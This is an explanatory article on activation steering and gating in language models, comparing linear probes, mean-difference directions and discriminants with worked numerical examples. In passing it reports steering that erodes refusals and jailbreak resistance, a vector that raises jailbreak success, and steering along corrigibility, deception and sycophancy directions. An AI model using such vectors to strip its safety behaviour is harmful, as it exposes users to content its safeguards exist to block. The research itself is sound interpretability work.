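# Linear Probes and Untrained Directions as Signals for When to Steer a Language Model

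## What does a gate do in activation steering, and what can supply its signal?

Activation steering techniques change how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer computes an update from the previous layer's activations and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a prediction of the next token. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model common in steering experiments, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each activation.

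Steering adds one more vector to those numbers. If h is the activation of a token at some layer, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction that pushes the model towards some behaviour such as refusing a request, and α is the steering strength, which sets how much of v is added. Researchers usually get v from contrasting examples, for instance by subtracting the average activation on compliant answers from the average on refusals. Steering doesn't change the model's weights. A large α can make the text incoherent, and a small one may have no effect.

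### What it costs to steer every input

Basic activation steering adds αv whatever the user asks, so a refusal vector can make the model refuse harmless requests too. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added a refusal vector to a small Qwen chat model, which then declined to name two countries that use the euro. In *OPIUM* (2026), a refusal vector lowered the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also lowered the share of full answers on 318 benign prompts from 56.3% to 38.4%.

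The damage extends beyond refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 67 behaviours by subtracting average activations. They tested the vectors that worked in three open-weight models, adding one at a time at every token of the prompt and answer. The prompts ranged from debugging code to comforting an angry customer. A separate model then scored each answer on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant shift, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour.

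Most of these shifts are small (the median is 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale). Many are probably the same change under different names, since a single pattern, how long and elaborate the answers are, accounts for about 64% of the variance. But roughly half of the significant shifts stay largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues remove that pattern.

Side effects also grow with steering strength. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found that those with an adjustable strength generally did more collateral damage as the model expressed the target concept more strongly. Plain mean-difference steering on Gemma-2-2B-it gained 0.31 points of concept expression but lost 0.27 points of relevance to the instruction and 0.26 points of fluency, all on scales from 0 to 2. On non-English prompts, the gain stayed about the same but both losses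 more than doubled.

A general benchmark can fail to show the harm that steering does. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless questions. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics moved by only a few points for most methods, but resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) got worse. With mean-difference steering, the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on jailbroken requests dropped from 0.55 to 0.27.

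### The gated equation

A gate is a rule that decides when to steer and how strongly. It enters the equation as one extra factor:

h′ = h + g(h)αv

The gate g(h) has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation. At 0 the activation is unchanged, and at 1 it receives the full push. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare two existing methods. Conditional activation steering (CAST; Lee and colleagues) has a hard gate, so g is either 0 or 1. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) has a soft gate, which can also take any value in between.

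*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) writes DSAS as a blend of the original activation and the steered one, (1 − g)h + g·T(h), where T is any steering function. If T(h) is h + αv, the blend reduces to h + gαv, the same equation as before. The blended form also covers interventions that do more than add a vector.

Their sample outputs show how a gate can keep steering from disrupting unrelated text. They steered a model away from the topic of bananas and gave it the words "Once upon a time" to continue. Without steering, the model began a story about an old man who lived in a forest. With mean-difference steering at every token, the continuation turned into remarks about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. With the gate, it continued as a story about an old man and his children, even though the nominal steering strength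 was twice as high. These samples are hand-picked, but they illustrate the mechanism. The story had little to do with bananas, so g stayed low and the gate added little of the steering vector.

Gates also differ in how often they are evaluated. Once its condition is met, CAST adds the steering vector at every later step of the generation. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) evaluate the gate at each token. They argue that many tokens already agree with the target behaviour, so steering them gains little but still moves the activation away from the values that occurred in training, and that these displacements add up over a long answer.

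### The vector that pushes and the signal that detects

The gated equation requires choosing a steering vector v and a gating signal, which g uses to determine whether the condition for steering holds. The gating signal is a number computed from the activation, usually by measuring how far the activation lies along some direction w, which need not equal v.

CAST deliberately uses different vectors for detection and steering. Lee and colleagues take the steering vector from a contrast between refusals and compliant replies, and the condition vector, which only detects, from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. That makes sense, since harmfulness is a property of the request and refusal is a property of the answer. In the simpler of Eshraghi and colleagues' two gates, one fixed vector both measures how closely a token aligns with the target behaviour and steers the tokens that align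 least. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains only the gate and keeps the steering directions frozen, so it also separates detection from steering during training.

A direction that is good for detection need not be a good steering vector. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented places. A direction that separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly lay about 83° from the direction that made the model refuse, and the refusal direction was a much weaker detector. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code formatting, a single vector worked for both detection and steering. The experiments are small (100 questions in the main set, and no model above 9 billion parameters), but one clear case is enough to show that the two directions can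 differ.

### Scores, thresholds, accuracy and AUROC

Most gating signals are linear scores:

s = w·h + b

A linear score s is computed by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in a vector w, adding up the products, and adding a constant b. In a trained probe, w and b come from fitting a classifier to labelled activations. For a fixed direction, a formula gives w, and there is normally no b. A hard gate also needs a threshold, and steers when s is above it.

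Suppose a gate should fire on harmful prompts only, and that six prompts get these scores:

| Prompt | Harmful? | Score | Fires at threshold 0? | Fires at threshold 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.1 | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 1.4 | yes | yes |
| C | no | 0.9 | yes | no |
| D | yes | 0.3 | yes | no |
| E | no | −0.5 | no | no |
| F | no | −1.2 | no | no |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the gate decides correctly. At a threshold of 0 the gate wrongly steers C, and at a threshold of 1 it wrongly leaves D unsteered. Accuracy is 5/6 either way, but in practice the two mistakes may matter very differently.

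AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Three harmful and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them, all except D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 means the scores order the examples no better than chance, and 1 means every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

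Adding 5 to every score leaves the order and the AUROC of 8/9 unchanged, but a gate with its threshold at 0 then fires on all six prompts, and its accuracy drops to one half. Such offsets occur in practice. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the scores of a logistic regression probe are centred at zero, whereas raw projections onto a mean difference are not. Zero is therefore a natural threshold for the probe but an arbitrary one for the mean difference.

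### What "untrained" means

Writers on steering use "untrained", "training-free" and similar words loosely, and it helps to ask what each kind of direction takes from the data.

A random direction comes from a random number generator, so it requires no labels or examples, and it has no particular reason to line up with the condition a gate should detect. It is mainly useful as a control. (Yang and colleagues use a slightly different random control. They shuffle the labels and then subtract averages as usual, so it does use the examples' activations.) A random direction can still affect behaviour when used as a steering vector. Ong and colleagues found that random directions moved their scores by only about 0.007 points, but in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) one random direction lowered the measured rate of a category labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest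 strengths. That result comes from a single direction in a single model, so it is weak evidence about random directions in general, but it is a good reason to include one as a control.

A mean difference is the average activation of one class minus that of the other. Computing it requires sorted examples of both classes but no classifier. Bajwa and Poesio say this step requires "no learning", Yang and colleagues call it "optimization-free", and Fereidouni and colleagues call their own gates "training-free", although they compute them from contrasting examples. A principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, also involves no classifier. CAST takes both its vectors from the first principal component of contrasting examples.

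A fixed direction can overfit even though it isn't trained, so it needs held-out data just as a probe does. When each activation has far more numbers than there are examples, the difference between two groups' average activations will separate almost any two groups, even if the examples were labelled at random. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports an example from a search for a direction that marks when a model is about to give in to a user's objections. On Llama-3.2-1B, the mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.708 on the examples used to compute it. Under cross-validation, which scores only examples left out of the calculation, it reached 0.548, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

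A logistic probe is a trained classifier. In DSAS, it converts the score s into a probability p between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p if its label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if its label is 0. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues needed only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences to train the probe, and they used the resulting probability directly as g. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, while a logistic probe optimises how well it classifies all the training activations.

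A fixed direction still needs a threshold before it can run a hard gate, and setting that threshold usually involves labels. Lee and colleagues use a grid search to choose the best combination of layer, threshold and direction of comparison (whether the gate fires above or below the threshold). Identifying the best combination requires prompts whose correct answer is known, so CAST still tunes its gate on labeled data even though it gets its direction without fitting a classifier. Eshraghi and colleagues avoid using labels for this step by fixing a budget, the fraction of tokens they are willing to steer, and setting the threshold to meet it. However, this fixes the amount of steering in advance, regardless of how much the text needs.

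### Detecting, changing behaviour and gating

Three questions about directions and gates are easy to run together, and they call for different experiments.

We can find which direction best detects a condition by comparing the directions' accuracy or AUROC on labelled examples, without steering the model.

To find which direction best changes behaviour, researchers add each vector to the model's activations and look at what the model writes or how its predictions shift. Bajwa and Poesio tested the same directions for both detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the better detector and the mean difference gave the better steering vector. For sycophancy, meaning deference to a user's mistaken belief, the results were reversed, which they attribute partly to the data rather than the two methods.

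Neither of the other experiments can show which gate gives the best results in use, because that depends on what steering does at the moments the gate picks and what would have happened had it picked others. To test this, *VERS* (2026) compares two gates on a reasoning model. One uses a probe to decide where in the text to suspend steering, and the other suspends it at random, for blocks of the same length. The probe left 27.8% of the points unsteered and the random rule 28.2%. Because these amounts are nearly equal, any difference in results would have to come from where steering was suspended.

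## How are steering directions made from contrasting examples?

Most steering vectors, and most of the fixed directions that gates read, come from contrasting examples. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two stages: reading (finding the direction) and control (using it to change the output). The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Write pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour. One pair in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one.
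2. Run the model on both copies and record the activation at one layer and one token. The last token is a common choice because its activation can draw on all the text before it.
3. Subtract the activation without the behaviour from the activation with it.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector v.
5. Try v at several layers and strengths on questions that played no part in steps 1 to 4, and keep a combination that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text.
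6. Add αv at the chosen layer while the model generates its answer.

If a⁺ᵢ and a⁻ᵢ are the two activations for pair i, and there are N pairs, steps 3 and 4 are

dᵢ = a⁺ᵢ − a⁻ᵢ  and  v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

### A mean difference from three pairs

This example uses an activation with three numbers to show the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands. The first number changes with the behaviour, the second with the subject of the question, and the third with neither.

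| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, −1) |
| 3 | (2, 8, 2) | (1, 8, 2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Average | (3, 4.67, 1) | (1, 4.67, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, 0, 0). The second number varies most in the table, from 1 to 8, but each question appears once on each side, so the effect of its subject cancels. The third number rises in one pair and falls in another, so those changes also average to zero. With only three real pairs, such differences would rarely cancel completely, so researchers prefer to have hundreds.

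The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the examples don't need to be paired, but the two sets need to have the same content on average. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the version without pairs. One of its experiments takes 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones from different collections, which may not cover the same subjects. Suppose the table's three examples without the behaviour had come from other questions and had 2, 1 and 3 as their second numbers. The steering vector would then be (2, 2.67, 0), which reflects the subject more than the behaviour.

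Adding the mean difference at a strength of 1 moves the average activation of the examples without the behaviour exactly onto the average of those with it, in this case from (1, 4.67, 1) to (3, 4.67, 1). Bajwa and Poesio rescale all their directions to have this property, because otherwise a longer vector would seem to steer better just because it changes the activations more.

Steering also adds the same amount wherever the activation starts, so if the first number is already 3, it becomes 5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of the method, because the strength α alone doesn't determine how strongly the steered model will show the behaviour.

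### From one pair to hundreds

Activation addition, the method that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced, needs only one pair of prompts. To make text more affectionate, they subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on "Love":

v = h(Love) − h(Hate)

Padding gives the two prompts the same number of tokens, so v contains one difference for each token position. The method then multiplies v by the steering strength c and adds the result to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Without steering, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but adding the vector made it continue with a declaration of love.

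One pair can be enough for a simple topic. On GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a vector for weddings produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without steering. The effects were smaller on harder targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3 8B. When Turner and colleagues steered Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews positively, the success rate rose from 41.7% to 66.9%, but the disfluency score also rose, from 6.1 to 15.2.

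When v comes from a single pair of prompts, it also includes any unintended differences between them. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs to find their showcase examples, and they list some vectors that failed. Users also have to find a layer and strength that work.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs instead. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two options. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al., after the first author's other surname.) For a question p, let c⁺ be the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and c⁻ the other letter. The steering vector is the average, over all questions, of

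a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)

where a is the activation at the answer letter. The two copies of each question are identical up to that letter. During generation, the method adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues chose a layer by testing every one at strengths of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger strengths degraded the text, so the researchers used only a limited range.

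"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" reports that CAA shifts all seven behaviours tested, but the effects in its tables are uneven. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer (accepting a change to the model's goals, for instance) from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. When the smaller model wrote free-form answers, steering raised GPT-4's average rating for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 on a ten-point scale but left its average rating for refusal at 4.62.

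Panickssery and colleagues observe that the dot product of the steering vector with each token's activation roughly tracks how much of the behaviour that token expresses. For example, the dot product with the refusal vector is positive for the words "I cannot help" and negative for a phrase about hacking into a friend's account. The same vector can therefore also provide a score for deciding when to steer. They also suggest steering fewer, better-chosen tokens, because steering every token limits how strong the steering can be before the text deteriorates.

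Later work varies which tokens are steered. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies CAA to refusal in models of up to 70 billion parameters and adds the vector at every token position. Pham and colleagues compare steering throughout with steering only while the model processes the prompt. "CAA" results from two papers may therefore come from steering quite different amounts of text.

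### Principal components

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave their name to the wider family of methods that read and control a model's internal representations. The extraction step most associated with their work replaces the average with the first principal component. For pair differences, this is the vector u of length 1 that makes the following sum as large as possible:

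(u·d₁)² + (u·d₂)² + … + (u·d_N)²

For the three pairs in the table, u is about (1.00, 0, −0.08), almost parallel to the mean difference. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment where the two techniques also gave similar vectors.

But they can give different results, depending on details of the calculation. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data, which here removes the direction we were looking for. In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 0), whose first component is (0.71, 0, −0.71), an equal mix of behaviour and noise. Reversing the sign of about half the differences beforehand avoids the problem, because their average is then close to zero. Running the analysis on the six activations instead of their differences also misses the direction, because most of the variation comes from the subject of the question and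 the first component therefore points mainly along the second number.

A principal component also has no natural sign, because u and −u give the same sum. Someone has to check, usually with labelled examples, which of the two points toward the behaviour. Because u always has length 1, it does not indicate how far apart the two classes are, so the steering strength has to account for that distance.

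### Choosing attention heads with probes

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) changes individual attention heads rather than the whole activation at a layer, as the methods above do. Each layer has several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens and contribute to what the layer adds to the activation. The method aims to make models answer more truthfully, and it starts from questions with answers labeled true or false.

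As Bajwa and Poesio describe the procedure, it first fits one logistic probe to each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on validation examples and keeps the best K. During generation, the output z of each selected head becomes

z′ = z + αθ

where θ is a direction for that head, and the other heads stay as they were. The direction need not come from the probe. The original experiments compared the probe's own direction with the difference between the class means, among others, and the mean difference steered best.

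The method uses probes to help choose which parts of the model to change, and it does this once, before anyone uses the model. After that, as Turner and colleagues point out, it adds the same vector at every position in the text. This differs from gating because no probe checks whether a particular prompt needs steering.

These constructions from 2023 are still the usual starting points and baselines. Bajwa and Poesio's range of steering strengths follows CAA's practice, and Pham and colleagues use a CAA-style multiple-choice test. Pham and colleagues also point out that if two classes have the same average along some direction but different spreads, the mean difference misses that distinction. To fix this, they map the activations into a larger space with a random nonlinear transformation and compute the mean difference there. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the success rate of a jailbreaking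 vector by about 6 percentage points over an existing method based on averages.

### What else gets into the vector

Subtraction removes only what the two sides have in common, so any other consistent difference between them ends up in the vector. In CAA, for example, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer token always separate by whether the token is A or B. If the answer showing the behaviour had been A in all three pairs in the table, and the letter A raised the third number by 1, the vector would be (2, 0, 1), and steering with it would also push the model towards answering A.

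Using each answer letter equally often for the behaviour makes the letters' contribution cancel in the average. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that earlier experiments by Tan and colleagues traced part of the unreliability of steering to models' preferences for particular answer tokens, even with balanced training data.

Plotting the activations gives a rough check on whether the behaviour can be extracted from them. Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations onto two principal components and looked for groups that matched the behaviour as well as the answer letter. These groups appeared about a third of the way through the layers, sometimes abruptly. For refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model, they were absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. A vector from an earlier layer might therefore capture mostly the answer letter.

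Words that give away the label can also affect the direction. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, one copy of each pair describes the model as an honest assistant and the other describes it as a deceptive one. Both copies then contain the same unfinished statement of fact. Bajwa and Poesio use only the activations on that statement, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would make the two classes trivial to separate. This excludes the activations on the label words, but the activations on later tokens can still contain information from them, so the resulting direction may partly represent having been instructed to deceive rather than deception itself.

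Their sycophancy data has a different confound. A sycophantic reply agrees with a user's false claim, so simply contrasting agreement with disagreement would produce a vector for agreement. To counter this, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples agree with a user who is right. This weakens the association between sycophancy and agreement but doesn't remove it, since all the sycophantic replies agree with the user.

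Leaked content changes the output in unintended ways when the direction is used as a steering vector. When the direction is used as a gating signal, leaked content makes the gate respond to the wrong thing, such as any polite agreement. The gate can still look accurate if the test examples share the same flaw.

### What predicts whether a vector will steer

Some behaviours are hard to steer even when the pairs match well. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built CAA vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers.

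The gap moved in the intended direction on average, but it moved the opposite way for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. At 50%, even a gate that identified every relevant prompt would apply a vector that moves the gap the wrong way as often as the right way.

Agreement among the pair differences was one good predictor of success. Braun and colleagues measured it by the cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector:

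cos(dᵢ, v) = (dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The three pairs in the table give 0.89, 0.95 and 1.00. Datasets with higher average similarity had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, the differences pointed in scattered directions, some perpendicular to the steering vector.

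When the differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, which shortens their average, v. The average length of the differences divided by the length of v is therefore at least 1, and it grows as their directions vary more. This ratio is 1.07 for the three pairs in the table. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the first author's master's thesis on the same model and datasets, reports ratios of around 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. The relative spread of the lengths was similar across datasets, which suggests that inconsistent direction matters more than inconsistent size.

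The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along v. To measure it, Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the vector and calculated the discriminability index

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average projections of the two classes, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. In the table, the activations with the behaviour project to 3, 4 and 2 and those without it all project to 1, so d′ is about 3.5. The steerable datasets formed two distinct clusters, while the others overlapped heavily. This makes sense, since adding one fixed vector can carry most activations from one cluster to the other only if the clusters are compact and well apart. Overlap also makes v a poor gating signal for the same behaviour, and the thesis confirms that d′ correlates with AUROC across the datasets. A trained probe may still find another direction that separates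 the classes.

Better prompts did not fix the unreliable cases. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which used different combinations of answer letters, instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The formats sometimes produced vectors for the same behaviour that pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format clearly steered better than the rest. Depending on the format, steering moved answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions.

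This comparison also shows that closer agreement among pair differences doesn't always make steering more reliable. With instructions and no answer letter, the differences agreed so closely that a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-set vector for most datasets, while the standard format needed about 100 pairs to pass 0.9. The instruction vectors still didn't steer more reliably. One plausible reason is that every positive example starts with the same instruction, so the differences may reflect the instruction more than the behaviour. All the tests also used the standard format, which may have put vectors made from other formats at a disadvantage.

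The evidence for both predictors is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions on one fairly old model. The thesis also measures separation on the same activations that produced the vector, so it may overstate the separation. But both predictors need only activations that researchers have already recorded, so they can identify weak steering vectors with little extra computation before anyone builds a gate to control when those vectors are used.

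## Does a trained probe detect a condition better than a mean difference?

A trained probe usually detects a condition at least as well as a mean difference, and sometimes much better, when new examples resemble its training data. On less familiar data, the probe's advantage can shrink, or the mean difference can detect the condition better. The mean difference is more often the better steering vector, even when the probe is better at detection.

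Both patterns appeared in the first comparisons. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li and colleagues, 2023), the mean difference steered best. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also used the mean difference to classify statements as true or false. As Bajwa and Poesio summarise the results, it was less accurate than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and about as accurate on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The mean difference also had a larger causal effect on the model's own true-or-false judgements than logistic regression did.

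### Why the two directions differ

A mean difference takes no account of how widely each class spreads. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and that in examples which meet the condition the first is higher by 2 on average and the second by 1. The mean difference is

D = (2, 1)

Suppose also that the two numbers vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The within-class covariance S is then a matrix with 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the gap of 2 in the first number is one standard deviation, and the gap of 1 in the second is two standard deviations. The second number separates the classes better, but D gives it half as much weight as the first.

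The Fisher discriminant corrects for the spread:

w = S⁻¹D

Because S is diagonal here, this divides each number in D by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The second number now has eight times the weight of the first. In real activations the numbers are also correlated, and S⁻¹ adjusts the weights for that. A number with the same average in both classes can then get weight if it helps to cancel the noise in another.

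To compare the two as detectors, we can again use the discriminability index d′, the gap between the classes' average scores relative to their spread. For a direction w,

d′ = (w·D) / √(wᵀSw)

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

- **Mean difference, (2, 1).** The gap is 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 and the variance is 4×4 + 1×0.25 = 16.25, so d′ is 1.24 and the AUROC is about 0.81.
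- **Fisher discriminant, (0.5, 4).** The gap is 0.5×2 + 4×1 = 5 and the variance is 0.25×4 + 16×0.25 = 5, so d′ is 2.24 and the AUROC is about 0.94.

The gap is 5 in both cases, but the discriminant's scores spread much less within each class. The second number alone has an AUROC of 0.92, so using only that number detects the condition better than the mean difference does. Under these assumptions, no other score has a higher AUROC than the discriminant. The discriminant and the mean difference have the same direction if each class spreads equally in every direction.

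Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers often have fewer examples than that. The estimated S then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by adding a constant k to every entry on its diagonal:

w(k) = (S + kI)⁻¹D

where I is the identity matrix. This defines a family of directions. A small k corrects fully for the spread, and as k grows, kI outweighs S and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example, the family looks like this:

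| k | Weights (first : second) | AUROC | Cosine with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 1 : 8 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 : 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.5 : 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| very large (mean difference) | 2 : 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Here the smallest k gives the best detector because we know S exactly. When we have to estimate S, a very small k relies on variances that we can't estimate well from the data, so an intermediate k often detects best.

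### How a logistic probe relates to the discriminant

If the classes are normal with equal covariance, the log-odds that an activation belongs to the positive class are a linear function of the activation, with weights S⁻¹D. Logistic regression fits this kind of function, so with enough data its direction converges to the discriminant, even though it never estimates S.

Researchers rarely have that much data. When activations have more dimensions than there are training examples, some direction nearly always separates the classes perfectly. Scaling up its weights then always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. As training continues, the direction approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary.

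Adding a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss restores a finite solution. Its strength λ has a similar effect to k. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the mean difference, measured in the units the probe uses.

The choice of this penalty affects how far a probe outperforms the mean difference. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared logistic probes with the mean difference in six models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, on six datasets covering topics such as sarcasm and hate speech. They fitted a separate probe at every layer, and for the mean difference they set the classification threshold halfway between the class averages. At the best layer, probes averaged 86.6% accuracy with a penalty tuned on validation data and 83.6% with a preset penalty, compared with 82.7% for the mean difference.

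Most of the tuned probe's lead of about 4 points over the mean difference came from choosing the penalty well. On the Common dataset, the mean difference beat the probe with the preset penalty in all six models. The tuned probe's lead grew to about 7 points when Gao and colleagues averaged over all layers, so a poorly chosen layer hurts the mean difference more than it hurts the tuned probe.

The mean difference is more stable, though. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training examples and recomputed each direction. Averaged across layers, the mean differences agreed with one another more closely than the probes did, probably because averages are easier to estimate than the finer structure a probe uses. At the most stable layers, the tuned probe was almost as consistent as the mean difference.

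In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used paired examples of hallucination in three models of about 7 billion parameters to measure how much of a classifier's advantage comes from covariance. A discriminant with a regularised covariance estimate, similar to w(k), closed about 73% of the gap between one-dimensional classifiers and classifiers that use every dimension. A ridge logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.952, and twelve more elaborate designs did no better. In that setting, most of the gain came from correcting for covariance, and nonlinear classifiers had little room to improve on it.

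### Why a better detector can be a weaker push

A detector can work well while giving little weight to a noisy activation value, even if that value differs greatly between the classes. A steering vector with the same small weight barely changes the value.

In the example, adding D to the average negative activation turns it into the average positive one. We could instead raise the discriminant's score by the same 5 points by adding about (0.15, 1.23), a push along the discriminant that hardly changes the first number. The resulting activation has a score typical of a positive example, but is not itself typical of one. If the later layers respond to the first number, the behaviour may not change much.

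A short derivation shows how the two directions are related. Let T be the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together, and let π be the share of positive examples. T combines the spread within the classes with the spread between them:

T = S + π(1 − π)DDᵀ

Multiplying T by the discriminant w = S⁻¹D gives

Tw = [1 + π(1 − π)DᵀS⁻¹D] D

The expression in square brackets is a single number, so Tw points along D. With equal classes, Tw in the example is (4.5, 2.25), which equals 2.25 × (2, 1).

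Tw lists how strongly each number in the activation covaries with the probe's score. Sadeghi and Becker call it the activation pattern, following work on brain imaging by Haufe and colleagues. So among natural examples, a higher discriminant score goes with a shift along D, although we compute the score along w.

This identity is a reason to expect D to steer better, but it doesn't prove it, because it describes correlations in the data, not how changing an activation affects the later layers.

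A probe's own score is a poor measure of whether steering worked. Gao and colleagues set the steering strength with a formula that moves the probe's probability to an extreme target, such as 0.9999. They reached the target for every layer and prompt they evaluated, but the formula nearly guarantees this. They acknowledge that reaching the target doesn't ensure good text, and separately had a language model judge the steered outputs. That test compared their probe with another method of estimating directions, not with the mean difference.

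### Detection and steering along one family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole family w(k) on both tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using a layer a little before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they computed directions from about 2,900 true and false answers to half of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. They tested detection on a similar number of answers to the other half. For sentiment, they split 2,000 Yelp reviews in half in the same way.

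They tried thirteen values of k and the mean difference itself. Because activations are much larger in Gemma than in Llama, they measured k in units of τ, the average within-class variance of the numbers in an activation. In the two-number example, τ is (4 + 0.25)/2, or about 2.1.

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the increase in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, each prompt was a review cut short and followed by the words "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the increase in the odds of a positive next word such as "great" over a negative one such as "terrible".

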